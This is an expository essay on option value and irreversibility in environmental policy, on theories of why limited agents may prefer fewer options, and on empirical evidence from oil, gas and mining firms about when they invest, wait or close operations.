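Leaving the valley alone keeps options open, but with a polluted lake, keeping them open may mean acting and paying for a treatment plant. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, describe lakes that fill with algae when sewage adds nutrients to the water. If the pollution stops early enough, the trout may recover over many years. If it stops too late, another species may have taken their place, and the trout may never return even after the water is clean. A government that treats the sewage can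 stop if it learns that the lake was in no danger, but one that does nothing can't bring the trout back if it later learns that people valued them.

The plant is an irreversible investment, so there can be a risk of loss either way. Climate policy is the best-known case. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes two conflicting forms of caution. Society can emit less now, in case the damage is severe and permanent, or invest less in pollution-control equipment, in case it turns out to be unnecessary and nobody can recover the money.

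In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) gives the example of a country that emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year and can end these emissions permanently for $2 billion, none of which it can get back. The pollutant disappears at 2 percent a year, and the interest rate is 4 percent. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of damage a year. That figure changes at random, with a volatility of 20 percent, but its expected value stays the same.

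Without uncertainty, the country should act once the damage reaches $16 per ton, so by the usual analysis it should act now at $20. Uncertainty doubles the threshold to $32, so the country should wait. The same formula gives the rule that a firm should sometimes wait until a factory is worth twice its cost. At a volatility of 40 percent, the threshold is about $60.

The example includes both kinds of irreversibility, but its assumptions favour waiting. The country must end all its emissions at once or do nothing, and reversing the policy later saves none of the cost. A real government can repeal a carbon tax, although it can't recover what power companies have already spent because of it. Damage in the example also rises in proportion to the amount of pollution, so there is no point at which an ecosystem collapses. But the result would hold even if the pollutant stayed forever, because the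 threshold for acting would fall only to about $21, which is still above the current damage.

Pindyck also reports an earlier result by Kolstad that faster learning is a reason to emit less now if cutting emissions involves no sunk costs. If some of the costs are sunk, it could be a reason to emit either more or less. Kolstad then simulated greenhouse gas policy in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), and found that the accumulation of gases had no significant effect and that sunk investment in controlling them had a small one.

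Although greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, their accumulation limits later choices only if people will want to reduce the amount of gas faster than they could by ending emissions. If they will only want to cut emissions sharply, they will still be able to. In some later models, the accumulation matters more than the sunk investment, so the balance depends on how a model represents the damage, especially the risk of catastrophe.

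Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, challenged economists' argument that the chance of learning more about warming was a reason to cut emissions further now. They showed that even the simplest model of warming fails the standard mathematical conditions for this argument. When they added learning to an empirical model, the chance of better information justified smaller cuts in most of the cases they tried.

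Such results are possible partly because people who will know more later can also adapt better, so they have less need to prepare for the worst. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a good whose consumption may cause damage in the future. In one standard class of models, expected scientific progress gives mildly risk-averse people a reason to consume less of the good now, but strongly risk-averse people a reason to consume more. The dividing line is the risk aversion of someone who gains equally from each doubling of consumption.

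Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that conditions like these are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that doesn't meet them may still support caution. They consider the true exceptions "somewhat special" and probably unimportant in practice. The debate is about choices of degree, such as how much carbon dioxide to emit. Nobody in it disputes the result for all-or-nothing choices like the dam, as long as the information doesn't depend on building it.

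### How large the value is in practice

Few estimates of quasi-option value exist for real projects. Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper gives a partly hypothetical one for a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Unlike ordinary corn, it grows back every year, and plant breeders might use it to create a cheaper crop. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a one in four chance that preserving its habitat would produce any such benefit. On that assumption, the expected future benefits were $0.763 billion from preservation and $3.111 billion from development, and the quasi-option value was $0.328 billion.

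That is about a tenth of the expected future benefits of development, but it could still change the decision. Someone who expected no news would plan to develop the land in the next period anyway, so by waiting they would lose only the current period's benefits of development. The government should therefore develop now only if the current benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion.

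The OECD chapter describes a study in which Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty about the value of Costa Rica's tropical forests justified preserving more of them. But this uncertainty mattered considerably less than more ordinary questions, such as how to count the benefits to people in other countries and how fast forests would become more valuable as they became scarcer.

A survey by Corrigan and colleagues (2008), also described there, suggests a much larger effect. They asked people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, and estimated how much compensation respondents would need to commit to paying now instead of taking another year to learn whether the improvement was worth it to them. This was more than 75 percent of their average willingness to pay. The survey had only 158 respondents and measured what people said they would pay, so it is weak evidence about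 what waiting was actually worth to them.

Costello and Kolstad think that quasi-option value usually changes a decision only when a project's benefits are slightly greater than its expected costs. They make an exception for mines, and illustrate it with an imaginary gold deposit that would earn 50 billion in profit. Mining it has a 1 percent chance of causing 51 billion in environmental damage, so mining now is worth 50 − 0.51 = 49.49 billion on average. If the project were a dam, nobody would give up years of such income to avoid so small a risk.

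But gold stays in the ground, and in the economist Harold Hotelling's theory of exhaustible resources, the profit from extracting a marginal deposit rises at the rate of interest, so its owner loses nothing by waiting. If the possible damage also stays the same in today's money, waiting until its size is known is worth 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 billion. Waiting is better because it gains 0.01 billion and the holding cost is zero. Actual mineral prices have tended to rise more slowly than Hotelling's theory predicts, and in this example even a small loss from delay would make it better to extract now.

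## The view that limited agents often do better with fewer options

People want options partly because they expect to learn more about the world, as a government does when it waits for a biologists' report on a valley. They also want options because they expect to learn about their own preferences. Someone who books a table on Monday for Saturday may not know yet whether they will want beef or chicken, so a restaurant that serves both is a safer choice than one that serves only beef.

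Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave the standard account of such preferences. Kreps studied how an agent ranks menus, meaning sets of options from which it will choose one later. An agent that is sure of its tastes judges a menu by its best item, so if it likes menu A at least as much as menu B, it gains nothing from a menu that combines the two. Kreps drops this requirement and assumes only that:

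- The agent can rank all menus consistently, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.
- If adding chicken to a menu makes it no better, adding chicken to a longer version of that menu makes the longer one no better either. (The same goes for any other item or group of items.)

An agent with these preferences over a finite set of items behaves as if it were unsure of its future tastes but expected to know them by the time it chose. Its value for a menu M has the form

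V(M) = Σₛ p(s) × max u(x, s), taking the best x in M for each s.

Here s is a taste the agent might turn out to have, p(s) is the probability of that taste, and u(x, s) is how much the agent would like item x if it had taste s. Unlike the average in POWER, this average reflects the agent's own uncertainty, as in the example of the driver who would hear the address before reaching the fork.

The numbers below come from an example in Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*. The diner is equally likely to turn out to want either dish:

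| Dish | Utility if the diner wants beef | Utility if the diner wants chicken | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Chicken | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

A diner who knows which dish she wants before ordering gets a value of 4 from a restaurant that serves both chicken and beef, and an average of 3 from one that serves only beef. So adding chicken to the beef menu is worth 1 to her. Under Kreps's second assumption, adding an item can never lower a menu's value. The essay *Harmful Options* gives the intuition that an agent offered something worse than its current choice can always keep that choice.

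### How an extra option can hurt

That intuition fails if the agent has trouble staying with its choice. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone deciding in the morning where to eat lunch. She isn't hungry yet and would prefer a vegetarian meal, but she knows that at lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. In their model, a menu M is worth

U(M) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), with x and y both chosen from M.

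The number u(x) is how much she would value meal x if it were the only one on the menu, and v(x) is how much it tempts her. At lunchtime she picks the meal with the highest u(x) + v(x). The effort of resisting makes her worse off by the v of the most tempting meal minus the v of the meal she eats.

Suppose the vegetarian meal has a u of 10 and a v of 0, while the hamburger has a u of 4 and a v of 3. If both are on the menu, she eats the vegetarian meal, since 10 + 0 is more than 4 + 3, but the menu is worth only 10 − 3 = 7 to her. She would give up as much as 3 to eat somewhere without hamburgers, even though she wasn't going to order one. If the hamburger's v is 8, she orders it, and the menu is worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as a menu with only hamburgers. She would then give up as much as 6 to eat somewhere without hamburgers. She can't lose more than 6 however tempting the hamburger is, because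 she no longer has to resist it once she gives in.

Earlier theories of temptation, starting with Robert Strotz's in the 1950s, treated a person in the morning and the same person at lunchtime as two selves with different preferences. Taking the hamburger away then helps one self and frustrates the other, so it is hard to call it an improvement. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has a single set of preferences, and she is better off without the hamburger. In their model, only the most tempting item counts as a temptation, so adding a second, less tempting hamburger does no further harm. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009) lets several temptations act at once.

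Sarver's diner, by contrast, must order *before* she learns whether she wants beef or chicken, and she will regret ordering the wrong dish. Her regret is K times the difference in value between the dish she ate and the dish on the menu that would have been best. Ordering beef from the full menu gives her 3 − K on average, and ordering chicken gives her 2.5 − 1.5K. She therefore orders beef however strong her regret is, and she would give up as much as K to eat at a restaurant that served only beef. Adding chicken to a beef-only menu lowers her average payoff by K, whereas it would raise it by 1 if she learned her tastes before ordering.

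One objection is that she could also regret having picked the beef restaurant. Sarver accepts this and shows that the model measures only the additional regret from choosing within a menu. If regret about the restaurant has strength K₀ and regret about the dish has strength K₁, she will rank menus as if K were K₁/(1 + K₀). When both are 0.6, she chooses a restaurant as if K were only 0.375. Regret can also make long searches unattractive. Irons and Hepburn (2007), in *Regret theory and the tyranny of choice*, added regret to three models of search and found that, beyond a certain number of options, agents who felt regret did worse as the number rose.

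A third reason to want a shorter menu is that choosing takes work. In *The Price of Flexibility* (Ortoleva, 2008), a customer compares three phone companies. Company A offers three calling plans, company B offers those and three more, and company C offers B's six plans and 34 others. The customer prefers B to A because one of the extra plans may suit her better, but she prefers B to C because she doesn't want to study 40 plans. Ortoleva values a menu roughly as Kreps does, then subtracts a penalty for the thinking it requires, which can include searching the list and working out what one wants. Adding an option can also make choosing easier, as it would if a wine list also offered ten million dollars.

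None of these theories involves a rival. The diner would gain from a shorter menu even if nobody else knew about it, whereas Omohundro's agent gained by adding a desire for revenge because its opponent could see the change.

### Telling the reasons apart

An agent's ranking of menus may not reveal why it prefers a short one. Sarver proves that if the strength of regret can depend on how things turn out, regret and a fixed set of temptations can explain exactly the same rankings. The two explanations also predict the same choices from each menu, so observing those choices doesn't help.

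If K is 0.6, the menu with both dishes is worth 2.4 to Sarver's diner, less than chicken alone, the worse of the two dishes. Ranking a menu below every item on it is more informative because the effort of resisting temptation can't explain it, since she could give in and get the tempting item without any effort. The effort of thinking could still explain it. Sarver adds that this depends on what counts as temptation, because someone who gives in and then feels guilty might also rank the menu below everything on it.

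It is easier to separate the explanations by changing the agent's circumstances. Each change below removes one reason for wanting the shorter list:

| Change | Temptation: still wants the shorter list? | Regret: still wants it? | Cost of thinking: still wants it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can order before the craving starts | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent will never learn how the other options would have turned out | Yes | No | Yes |
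| The agent has to study both lists anyway | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row uses a device from Ortoleva's theory. Suppose the phone customer has to pick one plan from B's list and one from C's before a lottery decides which company she gets. She has to study all 40 plans whatever the odds. If the work was her only reason for avoiding C, she should want the odds to favour C, which has everything B has and more. In these models, temptation and regret make her worse off the more likely she is to get the longer list, so someone who avoided C for either reason would still want the odds to favour B. On the second row, Ortoleva cites an experiment in which people avoided a long list about as often whether or not they would later learn which option was best, which suggests that regret was not the main reason.

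### How many options are worth looking at

The effort of thinking is the easiest of the three to quantify. Suppose an agent must choose one of n options whose values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best option is worth n/(n + 1) on average, as in the calculation of POWER. Unlike in that calculation, the agent doesn't know the values in advance, and inspecting each option subtracts 0.01 from the agent's payoff.

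If the agent has to inspect the whole menu, adding the nth option raises the average value of the best one by

n/(n + 1) − (n − 1)/n = 1/[n(n + 1)].

The ninth option adds 1/90, or about 0.011, which is slightly more than the cost of inspecting it. The tenth adds 1/110, or about 0.009, which is slightly less. The best menu therefore has nine options:

| Options on the menu | Average value of the best | Net value if the agent must inspect all | Net value if the agent may stop early |
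|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.86 |

An agent that must inspect everything would do slightly better with one option than with 50. The last column is for an agent that can inspect the options one at a time and stop whenever it likes. Suppose the best option it has seen so far is worth b. The next option has a probability of 1 − b of being better, and if it is, the average improvement is (1 − b)/2. Inspecting it therefore adds (1 − b)²/2 on average, which equals the 0.01 that each inspection subtracts when b is about 0.86. The agent should take the first option worth at least that much, or the best on the menu if it never finds one. This is Simon's satisficing, with the standard set according to how much each inspection subtracts. On a long menu the agent will inspect about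 seven options on average.

If the agent can stop early, a longer menu never hurts it, though going from 20 options to 50 adds only 0.002. A longer menu also doesn't hurt if the agent must decide beforehand how many options to inspect but can ignore the rest without penalty. It can inspect any nine and get 0.81, whether the menu has nine options or 9,000.

The best number to inspect also depends on how much the options differ and how their values are distributed. If their values ranged from 0 to 10 and inspection still cost 0.01, the best menu for an agent that had to inspect everything would have 31 options. If they ranged only from 0.48 to 0.52, it would have one. If the average were still 0.5 but there were no upper limit and high values became steadily rarer (an exponential distribution), the nth option would add 0.5/n, so it would be worth having about 50. An agent should therefore keep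 looking for much longer when it might find something far better than anything it has seen than when it is choosing between near-identical phone plans.

### Plans that close questions

In these calculations, the options stay available while the agent inspects them. In practice, thinking takes time, and an option may disappear while the agent is still considering it.

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions are parts of larger plans, which are usually incomplete. Suppose someone decides on Monday to take the nine o'clock train on Friday. Her plan requires her to work out how to get to the station, and it rules out a meeting at ten. It also lets her spend the week thinking about other things instead of comparing the train with driving, flying and staying at home. An agent with limited time to think needs to treat some questions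 as settled so that it can work on the rest. An agent with unlimited time would gain little by deciding early, since it could compare all its options again at each moment.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack's *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988) applied this idea to the design of artificial agents. In their design, one of the main purposes of a plan is to limit how much further reasoning the agent does. When a new option conflicts with the plan, a filter normally discards it without a full comparison, but an override lets it through if it looks important enough. The test for importance has to be quick, because the filter wouldn't reduce the agent's reasoning if the agent had to fully evaluate each new option before deciding whether to consider it.

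Such an agent will sometimes carry out a plan that it would have dropped if it had thought again. Defenders of the design accept this but argue that the agent will still do better overall. Bratman doubts that results alone should be the standard for how firmly a person sticks to an intention, but suggests that they may be the right standard for designing an artificial planner with limited resources.

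In 1990, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built Tileworld, a simulated world in which researchers could measure those results. An agent moves around a grid, carrying tiles to holes and avoiding obstacles, and scores points for each hole it fills. Holes, tiles and obstacles appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets, and the world keeps changing while the agent is thinking.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version in 1991 to compare "bold" agents, which finished each plan before reconsidering, with "cautious" ones, which reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they spent their time filling holes. When it changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they noticed sooner that a plan had become hopeless.

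Pollack later ran a larger experiment in a richer Tileworld, described in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. Agents in the original Tileworld had little to think about because every task was to fill a hole. In the new version, an agent also had to keep itself fueled and could build stockpiles of tiles. It scored more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape, and it used fuel faster when it carried more tiles. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent needs to move one step.

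The most committed agents seldom reconsidered before finishing a plan, and the least committed stopped to weigh every change they noticed. On average the most committed scored higher at every rate of change, though the gap wasn't enormous. The table gives the t-statistic for the gap at some of the rates, which is the size of the gap divided by its margin of error. Values above about 2 rarely arise by chance:

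| Rate of change in the world | t-statistic for the advantage of commitment |
|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 7.0 |
| 40 | 3.2 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.7 |

The gap also grew at first and then shrank. Pollack explains this by two effects that both increase with the rate of change. In a slow world, few new options come up and the agent has time to consider them all, so a filter saves little. As the world speeds up, there are more options to consider and less time to act on them, so the filter saves more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so ignoring a good opportunity does more harm. At the fastest setting, both kinds of agent failed at nearly everything. Past a certain point in either direction, making an agent more committed stopped improving its score, and making it less committed stopped lowering it.

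Kinny and Georgeff found that cautious agents did better at high rates of change, but Pollack's results differ there. The two experiments used different filters and tasks, so neither settles how firmly an agent should stick to its plans in general. Both show that constant reconsideration can be a mistake even for an agent that feels neither temptation nor regret and whose only goal is a high score.

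### Is it enough to ignore the extra options?

A committed Tileworld agent keeps all its options. It can still turn aside for a new hole, but it does better by not stopping to consider whether it should. Those who say that more options are always better could therefore reply that a limited agent should keep its options and ignore most of them.

The reply works well when the problem is the effort of thinking, provided that the agent can decide how much to think. Ortoleva reports Haluk Ergin and Todd Sarver's result that an agent never prefers a smaller menu if it chooses the best amount of thinking for itself and has no other reason to avoid options. If the phone customer has this control, she can make company C as good as B by reading the first six plans and ignoring the other 34. Ortoleva's customer prefers B because she expects to do the extra thinking if she goes to C.

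Gallow argues that it can be rational to want a curated list, because a larger menu takes more deliberation. Suppose an expert whom the agent trusts picks out the best nine of the 50 options in the earlier example. The agent can then take any of the nine without looking and get 0.90 on average, which is more than it could get by searching for itself. But the agent could do just as well if the expert marked the nine and left the other 41 on the menu. The benefit comes from the expert's information, which the agent can use without giving up any options. Gallow also mentions that other people may resent someone who has a larger menu than they do, a drawback that ignoring options wouldn't remove.

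For agents prone to temptation or regret, removing an option can be better than leaving it unused, because ignoring it doesn't help much. The diner who eats the vegetarian meal has already decided against the hamburger but is still worse off because it was available. Sarver's diner may stop thinking about the chicken after ordering beef, but if she later finds she would have preferred it, she will regret her choice.

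Another reply is that more computing power reduces what an agent loses by thinking. If inspecting an option subtracted 0.0001 from its result instead of 0.01, an agent that had to inspect everything would do best with 99 options instead of nine, and its net result would rise from 0.81 to 0.98. Thinking faster has a similar effect in Tileworld. To an agent that thinks and moves ten times as fast, the world seems to change a tenth as quickly, so if the world was already fairly slow, commitment becomes less useful. This wouldn't follow if the changes came from other agents that had also become faster.

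But the number of options can grow much faster than computing power. There are 1,024 possible plans for settling ten yes-or-no questions, and about a trillion for settling 40. A computer a thousand times faster can check every plan for only about ten more questions in the same time. Better search methods avoid checking every plan, largely by discarding whole groups of plans without examining each one, much as Bratman's filter does. So even a very powerful agent must leave most of its possible plans unexamined when it faces a complicated problem.

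More computing power could reduce an agent's regret if it helped the agent predict how each option would turn out. It would not by itself remove temptation, which depends on what the agent wants when it chooses.

How much an agent should give up for more options also depends on how much it loses by examining each one. In the example where the agent may stop early, going from 20 options to 50 is worth 0.002 if each look loses the agent 0.01, and 0.028 if looking loses it nothing. A more capable agent therefore has reason to give up more for the same 30 options, but even an agent with no limits on its thinking should give up less than 3 percent of the value of a perfect option to get them.

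## Whether firms wait as the theory says they should

Oil, gas and mining companies leave detailed records of when they invest, so economists can compare what they do with what the theory of real options recommends. Some of this evidence concerns what firms pay. Kellogg (2010), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, cites a finding by Paddock, Siegel and Smith that option pricing predicted the value of offshore oil leases better than the usual calculation of present value. But most of it concerns whether firms that already own an option wait as long as the theory recommends before using it.

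### Oil wells and unpredictable prices

Kellogg studied "infill" wells in Texas, which reach small pockets of oil that older wells left behind. The cost of drilling one is almost entirely sunk. Its monthly output typically halves within seven months, so oil prices over the next year or two matter most. Kellogg kept only fields with a single operator, where no competitor could drain the oil while the firm waited. That left 1,150 wells drilled between 1993 and 2003, and 6,637 fields where nobody drilled. Most of the firms were small.

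According to the theory, firms should drill less when oil prices become harder to predict. Kellogg used the prices of oil options to infer how much volatility traders expected, then estimated how strongly drilling responded to it. On Kellogg's scale, 0 means firms ignore changes in volatility and 1 means they respond exactly as much as they should. The estimate was 1.039, with a standard error of 0.064.

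In one of Kellogg's examples, a firm expects a well to produce 17,000 barrels at $30 each and to cost about $413,000 to drill, so drilling now would gain it about $97,000. If volatility is 34 percent, which is high for the period, the option to drill is worth $148,000. Drilling at once would therefore lose the firm about $51,000, which is the most it should pay to keep the option open. Kellogg doubts that small firms solve the equations, but suggests that they have developed rules of thumb that come close. If so, a bounded agent can value an option well without calculating its value.

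Much of this evidence comes from the oil price crash of 1998, when volatility rose and stayed high. Prices had recovered by 2000, but drilling returned to only about two-thirds of its earlier level. When Kellogg allowed for the possibility that something else had reduced drilling from July 1998 onwards, a response of 0.416 fitted the data almost as well as one of 1.060. Kellogg found little support for other causes, such as a shortage of engineers. The 2014 journal version kept the conclusion that the size of the response matched the theory.

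The test also concerns how firms respond to changes in volatility, and they could respond correctly while still drilling too early. Kellogg could not observe how much oil each firm expected to find, and had to infer it from when firms drilled. If every firm drilled at 80 percent of the right threshold, the model would fit the data equally well by overstating the oil expected at every site by a quarter.

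### How early is too early?

Décaire, Gilje and Taillard could address this question because they had a separate estimate of what each well would produce. They studied shale gas in Oklahoma, where a firm that has drilled one well on a square-mile plot can add others for as long as the first keeps producing. That is usually at least 20 years. The first well's output helps predict what the next will yield.

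Their 2017 draft covered 819 of these options in one gas field. On average, firms that drilled again had waited only 22 months. They drilled when the expected gain was $1.25 million, although keeping the option was worth an estimated $2.60 million. Under other reasonable assumptions, the shortfall ranged from 32.5 to 76.2 percent. The 2019 version covered 2,853 options across the whole state. Firms had exercised 680 of them by the end of 2016. The average well was worth $6.66 million when drilling began, compared with a threshold of $7.08 million.

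Décaire and colleagues call this difference of $0.42 million "forgone value", but as with the $100 million factory, the distance from the threshold overstates the loss from acting early. The 2017 figure of $2.60 million also seems to be the gain at the threshold, not the value of the option, because the draft describes firms as drilling 52 percent below the "trigger value". On that reading, the threshold formula gives much smaller losses for a well with the reported average figures:

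| | Gain from drilling at once | Gain at the threshold | Value of keeping the option | Loss from drilling early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 draft | $1.25m | $2.60m | $1.47m | $0.22m |
| 2019 version | $1.92m | $2.34m | $1.95m | $0.03m |

The average loss across real wells would be higher, because doubling the shortfall roughly quadruples the loss. In the 2019 version, the median shortfall was $0.87 million, which would mean a loss of about $0.1 million on an otherwise average well. Many firms seem to have drilled too early, but the mistake was probably much less expensive than the 2017 draft suggested.

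### Learning from the neighbours

Some of the apparent mistakes may not have been mistakes. Each plot in Oklahoma has eight neighbours, and a firm that drills on one of them reveals something about the rock, how deep to drill and how best to fracture it. Décaire and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in neighbours' drilling made a firm 11 to 38 percent more likely to drill. For comparison, a one-standard-deviation increase in gas price volatility made drilling 14 percent less likely, and the same increase in the gas price made it 26 percent more likely.

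Neighbours might also drill at the same time because they have similar rock. To rule this out, Décaire and colleagues used the fact that firms can't drill everywhere at once. Suppose two plots next to yours are equally promising, but one is its owner's best prospect and the other is its owner's fifth best. The first owner will probably drill sooner, for reasons unrelated to your land. Firms still responded to the neighbouring drilling that the researchers could predict from these rankings. Fear of losing gas to a neighbour is an unlikely explanation, because shale holds gas too tightly for a neighbouring well to drain it.

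When Décaire and colleagues accounted for what firms could learn from active neighbours, the share of wells that firms had drilled too early fell from 57 to 44 percent. This applies only to the wells that had such neighbours, about a third of the total. For the others, the gap between theory and behaviour stayed about the same.

The 2017 abstract reported that firms gave up 52 percent of their option value by not delaying. The abstract of the 2020 journal version does not mention early drilling, but it keeps the claim about neighbours and presents their decisions as equal in importance to volatility.

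If a firm's drilling reveals information to its rivals, each firm has a reason to let others drill first. Décaire and Wittry (2022), in *Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment*, tested this with 8,725 options in Oklahoma and Louisiana. When neighbouring firms held one standard deviation more undrilled plots, a firm was 13 percent less likely to drill at any given time. Because the number of rivals might depend on the quality of the rock, they turned to land grants from the 1800s and early 1900s. Where the government had divided an area among many settlers, a single company later found it harder to lease all of it, so more rivals ended up with plots there.

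They also estimated the benefit and cost of waiting. Firms that waited for their neighbours chose and designed projects that were 8.3 percent more valuable, but the delay cost them 7.4 percent of the project's value, which offset almost all of the gain from the information. Firms with a higher cost of capital, for which delay is more expensive, waited less.

More recent evidence of such learning comes from outside the gas industry. Bao and Götz (2025), in *Local peer effects and corporate investment*, used increases in US state corporate taxes to isolate the influence of nearby firms. They found that firms invest more when their local peers do, especially firms with more to learn. This supports the idea that firms act on what others reveal, but it doesn't measure how much firms would give up to wait for that information.

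### When construction takes years

The Texas wells took an average of 19 days to drill, so a firm that waited for a better price could take advantage of it fairly soon. But a copper mine needs a processing plant that takes about two years to build. In *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build*, Marmer and Slade (2018) studied 340 US copper mines that opened between 1835 and 1986 and found that greater uncertainty about copper prices made firms invest *sooner*.

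To see how this can happen, suppose a mine costs 20 to build and produces one unit of copper a year, at a running cost of 50. The price is now 50. Next year it will move up or down by the same amount, with equal odds, and stay there for the ten years until the firm's licence expires. The owner can leave the mine shut at no cost if the price is low. Ignoring interest, the firm's choices are worth:

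| Price change | Build now | Wait for the price, if building takes a year | Wait for the price, if building is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up or down 10 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Up or down 30 | 130 | 125 | 140 |

If construction is instant, the firm should wait in both cases, because it avoids building a useless mine if the price falls and misses nothing if the price rises. When building takes a year, a firm that waits for good news has an even chance of missing the first year of high prices. That year is worth 10 in the first row and 30 in the second, so the expected holding cost of the option to wait is 5 in the first row and 15 in the second. The expected benefit of waiting is 10 in both rows, since the firm has an even chance of saving the 20 that the mine costs. The larger price change in the second row therefore raises the holding cost above the benefit, and the firm should build now.

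This depends on the owner being able to leave the mine shut. If the owner had to run it at a loss whenever the price was low, building now would lose 20 on average. Owners of real copper mines have some of this freedom. When copper prices fell in early 2013, Chile's copper commission announced the postponement of several projects due to open that year.

Marmer and Slade's result held whether they assumed a construction time of one, two or three years, though it was weaker for three. Their records cover 150 years and have some gaps. They usually didn't know when a firm had acquired a deposit, so they assumed it had been available to develop for at least three years before construction began. They also had to estimate expected volatility from past prices, which in Kellogg's study were a much less reliable guide than the prices of traded options. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat delay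 as the mark of an agent that values its options, because an agent facing great uncertainty may commit early in order to be ready.

### Closing a mine and reopening it

The owner of a working mine can also close it until prices improve. Suppose a mine loses $1 million a year at the current gold price, and closing it would cost $2 million and reopening it $3 million. If the owner is confident that the price will recover within five years, the mine should stay open. If the mine were already closed, a small profit would not justify reopening it. So within some range of prices, a mine should stay as it is, whether open or closed, and greater volatility widens that range.

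In *When are real options exercised?*, Moel and Tufano (1999) looked for this pattern in data on 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. As gold fell from about $470 an ounce to $330 by 1993, the share of mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4 to 16 percent. The price then recovered until late 1995, but few mines reopened. With other factors at their averages, a mine had a 91.5 percent chance of being open if it had been open the year before, and a 16 percent chance if it had been closed.

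Volatility had a smaller effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in volatility raised an open mine's chance of staying open from 91.5 to 94 percent. Closed mines seemed less likely to reopen when volatility was high, as the theory predicts, but with only ten reopenings for economic reasons in the whole period, this could have been due to chance. Even so, a model fitted to the years up to 1996 correctly predicted 78 percent of the changes in 1997, and it did much worse without volatility and detailed costs. The 2002 journal version also concluded that the theory was a useful description of these decisions.

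*Reactivation of idled resources in uncertain environments* examines Texas drilling companies that idled rigs and later restarted them between 2010 and 2022. Uncertainty about demand made companies slower to restart, but less so for the most skilled operators. The proposed explanation is that crews lose their skills when they aren't working, a loss that doesn't appear in the accounts, and the best crews have the most to lose. Companies that had restarted many rigs before were more willing to wait, presumably because they expected to be able to restart cheaply.

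### Options that firms fail to give up

Moel and Tufano also found that closures depended on the rest of the firm, which should not matter if each mine is judged on its own. Among mines that had been open the year before, a firm's only mine had a 37 percent chance of staying open, compared with 65 percent for a typical mine whose owner had several. Mines were also more likely to stay open when their owners' other mines had low costs or the company as a whole was profitable. Mines in other states had as much influence as mines nearby, which suggests that shared equipment does not explain the pattern. Moel and Tufano suspect that firms use profits from good mines to support bad ones, partly because managers dislike closing mines and laying off workers. The evidence was weaker once they allowed for other lasting differences between firms.

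They point out that the theory can accommodate this reluctance by treating it as a closing cost. That makes the theory hard to refute, since it can justify almost any delay by assuming a high enough cost of acting. It also doesn't specify whose cost it is. A manager who keeps a loss-making mine open to avoid an unpleasant announcement may be choosing well by their own standards, while the shareholders bear the losses.

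Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal argued more generally in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004) that an option limits its owner's losses only if the owner abandons it when the news is bad. A share option expires on a fixed date, but a research project does not. When a project fails at its original purpose, managers can often find it a new one. This flexibility makes it harder to establish that the project has failed.

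Suppose a trial project costs 10 and has an even chance of success. If it succeeds, the firm can spend another 40 to earn 80. A firm that always stops after a failure gains 10 on average, since −10 + 1/2 × 40 = 10. But if it spends the 40 anyway after half of its failures, it loses another 10 on average and the option is worth nothing. Adner and Levinthal's argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But it implies that a firm that has trouble stopping failed projects should pay less for such options, just as a diner who expects to give in to temptation should pay less for a long menu.

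### Cash as an all-purpose option

Cash is the closest thing a firm has to the general-purpose resources on Bostrom's list, because it lets the firm take almost any opportunity or survive almost any setback, whereas a drilling lease is useful for only one thing. Cash also costs money to hold. A firm that keeps $100 million earning 4 percent instead of repaying a loan at 6 percent gives up $2 million a year. This is worthwhile if there is at least a 5 percent chance each year that, without the cash, the firm would have to forgo an investment that would gain it $40 million.

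Firms' behaviour broadly fits this reasoning. *The Determinants and Implications of Corporate Cash Holdings* (Opler, Pinkowitz and colleagues, 1999) covers listed US firms from 1971 to 1994. Firms with riskier income and better growth opportunities held more cash relative to their other assets. Large firms and those with good credit ratings, which can usually borrow when they need to, held less. So firms hold more cash when they are more likely to need it and have fewer alternatives, rather than simply accumulating as much as they can.

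Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2009), in *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?*, found that the average US industrial firm held 10.5 percent of its assets in cash in 1980 and 23.2 percent in 2006. They attribute much of the increase to firms saving as a precaution, because their income had become riskier and more firms depended on research, which is hard to finance with loans.

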